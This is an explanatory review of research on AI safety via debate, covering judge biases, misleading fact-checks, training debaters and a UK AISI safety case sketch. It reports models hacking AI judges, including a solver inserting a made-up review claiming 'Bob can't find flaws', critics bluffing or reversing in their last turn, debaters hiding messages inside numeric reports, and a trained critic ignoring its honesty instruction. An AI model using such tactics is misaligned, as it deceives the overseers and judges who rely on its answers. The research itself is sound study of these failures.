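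Agarwal and Khanna measured a confidence-weighted error rate, which is the judge's total confidence in wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all verdicts. If a judge gives one wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.9 and two right ones with 0.5 and 0.6, the weighted error rate is 0.9/2.0, or 45%, although only a third of the verdicts are wrong. For most models, this rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have contained too little detail to expose a falsehood, and longer ones may have contained more rhetoric than the judge could handle.

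But the false answer always had the confident tone and the true answer the neutral one, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes were due to tone. Measuring that would require some debates with a neutral liar or a confident honest debater.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, varied the two separately. They used four detective stories that the judges had not read. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. In one story, a star quarterback disappears because his mother has locked him in a room to keep him from playing. The false answer is that he staged the disappearance himself.

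The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles and left the other side's text unchanged. They rewrote the true side as often as the false side. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

| Style | Change to the altered side | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changed where facts from earlier in the debate appeared | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
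| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Judges chose the first speaker about 67% of the time when that side had the altered style, and about 50% of the time when the opponent had it. The overall shift, half that gap, is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but none of the four styles has a significant effect by itself.

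The estimate of 8.6 points may be too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues tested only manipulations that had already worked on a model. They kept rewriting each altered debate until it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The effect of length may also be partly due to content, because the longer version included an extra reason. The jargon test isolates wording best, but it had too few judges to establish an effect.

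People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may protect a judge, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it manipulative.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate content from rhetoric in simulated court cases. Some AI advocates received only the facts, while others also received a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If persuasion depended mainly on new legal content, the summary should have made a clear difference. The differences were small and statistically significant in only one of eight pairings of advocate and judge, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. This doesn't prove that rhetoric persuaded the judges,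 because capable advocates may have thought of the same arguments themselves.

### Speaking first or last

In most AI debate experiments, both sides write at the same time. When they take turns instead, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument in every round and has the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

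Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates in which they took turns speaking. If speaking order had no effect, the second speaker should win about 145 of them and would be unlikely to win 162 or more. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a one-sided match in which o3 won 76% of the debates.

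Speaking order may not be the whole explanation, because the first speaker had also chosen which side to defend. Before choosing, it was given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that this imaginary judge would like. The actual judge was instructed to be objective, so the first speaker may often have ended up defending the less appealing side. Swapping the two models wouldn't correct this if both chose the same side whenever they went first.

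In the detective debates, people seemed to favour the first speaker. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Judges therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that side was honest and 59% when it was dishonest, so honesty made very little difference to their choice. Their average accuracy was only about 52%.

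This comparison has a similar flaw, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The honest side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. If the first speaker happened to have the stronger case in most of the stories, the results would look much the same. An experiment would have to reverse the order within each story to rule this out.

Speaking order also affects some model judges more than others. Rahman and colleagues found that it influenced GPT-4o more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the models judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Since the bias can differ in size and perhaps in direction, experimenters can't correct for it by applying the same adjustment to every judge.

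### When the honest debater believes the false answer

Assigning sides creates another imbalance, because a debater may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe. In 2025, Carro and colleagues measured four models' beliefs by asking each question several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view. In debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 on the side it believed, but it did so much worse on the other side that its overall rating was about 100 points below o3's.

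This could also reflect the judge's beliefs. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, it usually already favoured the side a debater believed.

Another model, GPT-5, gave the higher quality ratings to arguments *against* a model's beliefs, without knowing which ones those were. It also rated them as better supported by evidence and more likely to attack the opponent. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI models. A model defending an unpopular position may have more to prove. Either way, a polished argument isn't a sign that the debater believes it.

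If debaters do argue better for what they believe, debate becomes less reliable on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Both debaters are usually copies of one model and share its beliefs, so when the model believes the false answer, the dishonest debater has the advantage of arguing for what it believes.

Suppose the honest debater normally leads by 350 Elo points, which gives a judge accuracy of 88%, and 100 of those points (an invented figure) come from believing the answer it defends. If the model believes the false answer instead, the honest debater loses those 100 points and its opponent gains them, so the lead shrinks to 150. Judge accuracy then falls to 70%, and the dishonest debater wins 30% of debates instead of 12%. This risk should be lower in debates about a story, because both debaters can read the text and are less likely to hold a false belief about it.

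The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. This is a further problem for the original 2018 rules, which let agents choose their answers. If both agents expect the judge to prefer the false answer, both may choose it, and then neither will defend the true one.

### A little fact-checking can make the judge worse

In an experiment from April 2026, letting the judge check some claims made style matter more. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent, but the judge did not. After reading a debate, the judge could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the same model, whether the description supported particular claims. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

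| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Dishonest wins, Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

A single check raised the larger judge's errors from about 6 to 28 in 318 debates. The smaller judge's error rate also rose, but only the increase with two checks is clearly larger than chance would explain. The result for 20 checks comes from just 39 debates, so the true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

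One published detail shows how a check turned a correct verdict into a dishonest win:

1. The honest debater claimed that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute.
2. The judge asked the fact-checker whether the text said so.
3. The text says that the Directorate paid, but doesn't mention whether anyone disputed the penalty. The correct reply was therefore "not addressed".
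4. The fact-checker answered "no".
5. This undermined the honest debater's case. The judge had picked the right answer when it could make no checks, but now picked the false one.

The honest debater added two words that the text didn't support, so the judge lost confidence in a claim that was otherwise true. This type of error explains about 60% of the cases in which checking misled the larger judge. A judge could make this error less often by asking about one fact at a time, such as whether the Directorate paid.

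The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of the cases where checking misled it. It picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater was right. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to its rival, and the dishonest debater argued that the rival had kept control of the mountain passes. Confirming that fact wouldn't settle the question, because the rival could hold the passes and still lose most of its income from tolls.

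A "yes" means little when liars also say many true things. Suppose 95% of the honest debater's claims would pass a check, and 85% of the dishonest debater's. If the judge starts at 50% and checks one claim at random, a "yes" should raise its confidence in that claim's speaker only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

A "no" should lower it to 25% if the fact-checker is reliable. With a single check, the judge also tests only one debater's claims. This may be why a few checks were worse than none, while 20 apparently did no harm.

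### True statements that mislead

Even a perfect fact-checker wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which facts to present. Suppose a story has seven lines that support the true answer and three that support the false one, and each side can quote three lines. The judge sees three genuine quotes on each side, so the evidence looks balanced. The equal limit is fair to the debaters, but it hides that most of the evidence in the story supports the true answer.

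A quote can also mislead when it is taken out of context. In the debate about Teena, the dishonest debater could easily have won if the honest debater had only repeated its own evidence instead of showing that the opponent's quote came from a different scene.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when every claim is accurate and the verdict is right, a debater can still choose among several ways to win, and it usually has one that also serves another purpose. For example, a debater might correctly argue that a bridge design is safe, but take all its examples from bridges built by one company. The judge reaches the right verdict about the design and also forms a good impression of the company.

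Holland and colleagues model this in a debate about a long calculation. One debater reports a probability for each step, and the opponent can stop the debate and ask the judge to test a report. The judge estimates the probability from samples, so it has to tolerate small errors. A debater can shift every report up or down within that tolerance to convey a hidden message. Each shift reveals very little, but the total revealed grows in proportion to the number of rounds and roughly with the square of the shift's size, up to the full message.

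One proposed remedy is to check groups of consecutive rounds for errors that keep going in the same direction. This limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work. The model behind the proposal doesn't predict how often debaters would make such errors, and it concerns side effects of correct verdicts, not dishonest wins. It does imply that rules requiring accuracy aren't enough to prevent dishonest wins, and that the honest debater also has to supply whatever the opponent left out.

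### What the countermeasures fix

Khan and colleagues dealt with position bias by averaging a model judge's accuracy over both orders. This keeps position from distorting the reported accuracy, but it doesn't correct any verdicts. When a swap reverses the verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the average counts the debate as half right. In the example at the start of this section, swapping would reveal the 20% of debates in which the judge decides by position. Discarding them would raise accuracy on the rest to 90%, but someone would have to settle the discarded ones another way. Swapping also isn't possible when debaters take turns, because replies would come before the arguments they answer.

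Tight word limits are a good remedy for length bias. Khan and colleagues accepted arguments of 70 to 150 words, so one side could still write twice as much as the other. In practice, GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target of 100 words, so two copies of it wrote arguments of similar length. Word limits don't reduce the influence of a confident tone or jargon.

Combining several votes helps when judges make different mistakes. Taking three votes from GPT-4-Turbo instead of one raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of its errors, so it must have been about 79% accurate with a single vote. Three independent votes would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points, and further votes would have raised it more. Votes beyond the third added nothing, so most of the remaining errors were probably ones the model makes consistently. Combining votes helped human judges much more, presumably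 because their errors differ more.

Judges should probably vote without talking first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that discussion made a panel of model judges less robust, and suggests that a dominant tone or an early argument can sway the other judges. This explanation is based on selected cases, not on a test that varied tone or timing.

Verified quotes are the most useful of these measures because they limit what a dishonest debater can invent. The judge still has to decide whether a genuine quote answers the question, as in the Tangier debate, where both sides' quotes were genuine.

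Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before deciding, much like the checklists proposed for courtroom judges. In their experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the quarterback story, the mother says her son left his lunch on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has seen it in his school locker. A judge who notices this has good reason to suspect her, but one who thinks mainly about motives could easily believe the boy wanted attention. Liu and colleagues haven't tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

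## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, so training makes whatever the winner did more likely in later debates and whatever the loser did less likely. A dishonest win during training therefore reinforces the behaviour that won, in addition to producing one wrong answer as it would in an ordinary experiment.

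### When lying pays

Suppose that on some recognisable type of question, the judge picks the false answer with probability *q*, whatever the honest debater says. A debater who can choose which answer to defend, against an opponent defending the other, wins with probability *q* by lying and 1 − *q* by being honest, so lying wins more often when *q* exceeds one half.

This holds even if both debaters can choose the same answer. Suppose *q* is 0.7, and debaters who defend the same answer each win half the time. Lying raises a debater's win rate from 50% to 70% against an honest opponent and from 30% to 50% against a lying one, so both debaters learn to lie and neither defends the true answer.

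The judge's overall error rate doesn't show whether debaters will learn to give false answers. Human judges were wrong in 12% of Khan and colleagues' debates. If the chance of error were 12% on every question, honesty would win 88% of the time and the errors would only add noise to the reward. But a judge who was wrong 80% of the time on 15% of questions, and never on the rest, would also have an error rate of 12%. If debaters could recognise those questions, training with that judge would teach them to answer all of them falsely.

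Khan and colleagues' voting results suggest that the danger is greater with model judges. Pooling verdicts removed most of the human judges' errors but only about a fifth of the model judge's, so the model's errors seem much more systematic.

This is a concern because training would have to rely mostly on model judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is far too much for people to judge quickly.

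### Training experiments in 2023 and 2024

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters based on Claude 2, a leading model at the time, on the hidden-story task. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. The judge was trained at the same time, using the correct answers.

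On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each accuracy figure averages over the same set of debaters, so the rise came from the judge's own training. The debaters also became more persuasive, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge still did much worse when the dishonest debater was the stronger one, though training reduced this weakness.

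In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues instead kept the judge fixed while they trained their debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. The debater, a small model, wrote two versions of a speech for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate from each. They then trained the model to produce speeches more like the version that left the judge more confident in its side. This training never used the right answers, yet judge accuracy rose by the 4 percentage points reported earlier.

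After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants trained without an opponent quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried the speeches on a different judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with one judge almost always did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a particular judge's weaknesses instead of by giving good reasons.

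Rebuttals made little difference in this experiment. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that competition itself discourages tricks, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one.

Both experiments assigned the sides, so neither could show whether a debater would choose to lie.

### The August 2026 experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains a model on rewards from an AI judge. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it.

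The researchers chose competition-style mathematics problems because a program can check the final answers. They used those checks to measure accuracy but not to train the model, except in one comparison run. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below 67% and soon passed it.

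1. Alice, the solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, also reasons in private and then writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, and does so eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of those votes that she wins. Bob's reward is the rest.
5. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

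Under these rules, Alice can win dishonestly with a wrong answer, and Bob can do so against a right one.

| Training | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | The judge | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Alice and Bob | The judge | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to the peak |
| Alice alone | The answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

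Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

To track judge hacking, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones scores about 0.73. If Alice then learns to fool the judge into accepting 20 wrong answers, and it also accepts 73 right ones, its accuracy falls only from 90% to 78%, but its coefficient drops to about 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone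 and held up much longer when Bob took part.

Some of that difference may be due to slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how soon hacking would have appeared at the lower rate. But Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through the debate runs, and her accuracy then held steady instead of collapsing. The 2-point advantage is also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability suggests because, as the researchers acknowledge, that figure treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

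### What Alice learned without an opponent

When Alice trained alone, she learned to write comments as if she were the judge or Bob, who wasn't there. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Over the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

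One published example is a puzzle in which a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

Alice assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 are left, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the older letters. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704.

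After the mistake, Alice added a made-up review that included "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted the answer. In its explanation, the judge had the secretary typing letter 9 last, whereas Alice had put it first. Both orders are possible, so the judge would have found the error if it had noticed the discrepancy.

In another run, Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. Alice's mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but her ability to convince the judge carried over comparatively well. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. That would make judge hacking easier to learn than the task, which could explain why such tricks spread.

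### What the critic changed

With Bob as an opponent, Alice no longer showed the same hacking behaviour late in training, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, she had to find the smallest value of an expression. She found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob replied that at this limit, a certain equation has only one real solution, but the problem requires three positive ones. The judge confirmed this and rejected her answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97.

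Bob also attacked correct solutions. When Alice solved a problem about a geometric sequence, he claimed that she had contradicted herself in handling a special case. The judge checked her algebra and found no contradiction.

The calculation of when lying is advantageous helps explain these results. It assumed that the judge errs whatever the honest debater says. An opponent cannot prevent those errors, but can correct errors that a good reply would expose. Alice's false assumption about the minimum was one of these, and Bob's critique removed the advantage of making it.

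The critic may have to learn alongside the solver. In early tests with a ready-made critic that wasn't trained further, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than training the solver alone. They also cite an experiment that imitated training by choosing the most successful of many drafts. In that experiment, optimising the critic as well as the solver added little. The two methods differ, so it isn't clear when a fixed critic is enough.

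Two methods without a critic did worse than ordinary training with the judge. Letting the judge choose between two of Alice's solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### Why judge hacking is still the expected outcome

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. In the early runs without a word limit, Bob, the critic, won almost every debate, and the accuracy of Alice, who proposes the solution, collapsed. Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might make.

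In some runs, the prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as in a run whose prompt told him to argue against every solution. The reward had overridden the instruction, so researchers can't rely on trained debaters to make the concessions that weakened dishonest debaters in earlier experiments.

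Training can still succeed if Bob lies, because developers would deploy only Alice's first response. In their summary of the study, the researchers compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Alice's incentive to answer correctly depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts her right answers and how often it accepts her wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's bluffing lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now makes many more errors, but a right answer still triples Alice's chance of winning. If Bob wins every debate, however, she gets the same reward for right and wrong answers and has no reason to solve the problem correctly.

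In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to approve the solution at first and condemn it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

Kenton and colleagues also tested players who start out trying to deceive. They told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training she tried to, though she once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in her visible solution. Later she ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, and her peak accuracy was similar to the ordinary runs. With the weakened judge, they told Bob to mislead as well. He kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice improved about as much as before.

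This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. A prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has acquired in training. Right answers also earned more reward on these problems, so the test doesn't show what Alice would do on questions where the judge favours the false answer.

Another result suggests that debate can fail even when the critic can tell that an answer is wrong. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when the researchers rewarded him for accuracy, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob's arguments may change the judge's verdicts too rarely, or the verdicts may be too noisy, for him to learn from them.

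Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in that source, however intelligent it is, unless something in the process prevents this. Debate prevented it on these mathematics problems, with word limits in place. On subjective tasks, where the judge has no clear facts to check, persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to tell from good answers.

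### Assuming that judges are reliable enough

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a safety case sketch that sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate training. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument is that training limits the agent's errors to a small share of cases, and that so few errors can't cause serious harm.

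One of its main assumptions is that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to settle. UK AISI expect random errors to average out over training, so the assumption is about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. Because people can't judge every debate, a model would imitate their verdicts, and developers would also need to show that the imitation has little systematic error of its own.

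Trial debates could supply some of the evidence. In mathematics, for example, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. But good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, and judges may have biases that researchers don't know about. Nobody has established how small the systematic error needs to be. UK AISI expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to support.

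A learned strategy could also go unnoticed if the average error rate is low. Suppose an agent is wrong in 1% of cases overall but nearly always wrong on one type of question. A project made up mostly of such questions would have an error rate far above 1%.

### Letting a debater block unreliable verdicts

UK AISI suggests that debate rules could let debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. Its researchers have outlined a version for cases where the judge is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which.

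1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a test that marks certain questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a share *ε* of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own.
4. Otherwise, the judge's answer stands.

With perfect players, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors that small. She can't win by steering the debate towards the judge's weak spots, because Bob can mark them.

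However, Bob can also overrule correct verdicts. Suppose *ε* is 1% and Alice correctly claims that a certain medicine works. Questions about that medicine make up far less than 1% of everything people ask, so Bob could mark all of them and win. To prevent this, designers could measure the 1% against the questions that come up in actual debates. But trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, and a judge's error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of its error rate on strange ones.

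Bob's test would also be too large to write down, so the researchers suggest using a frozen copy of Bob, much as in cross-examination. The copy accepts or rejects each question it is given, and testing it on sample questions shows whether it rejects too many. The copy must have worked out in advance which verdicts to distrust, which could be very hard.

The blocking rule is meant to prevent some dishonest wins. The assumption about judges deals with other causes of such wins, but only by assuming that certain errors are rare enough.

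| Cause of the dishonest win | Would the blocking rule prevent it? | Does the assumption about judges cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes a random slip | It isn't needed, because asking again would usually fix the error | Yes, because random errors should average out over training |
| The judge has a false belief about a narrow topic | Yes, if Bob recognises the topic and it falls within *ε* | Only if such beliefs cause few errors |
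| The judge favours length, confidence or position | Usually not, because the bias can affect too many questions | Only if developers can show that the effect is small |
| The honest debater misses decisive evidence | No, because the judge's weaknesses aren't the cause | No, the debaters' skill is a separate matter |
| The false argument is too long for anyone to find its flaw | No, because Bob doesn't know which step to challenge | No, the sketch treats this as a separate problem |
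| The question has more than one reasonable reading | No, because the dispute is about what the question means | No, reliable judging doesn't settle what the user meant |

UK AISI also warn that prover-estimator debate, the method used in the sketch, lacks the protection cross-examination offers against a debater who changes definitions within an argument.

The blocking rule is especially hard to use against a general preference for longer or more confident arguments, because Bob would have to mark nearly every question. Restricting the players can help, as the word limits did in the 2026 experiment, but developers can only write rules against weaknesses they know about.
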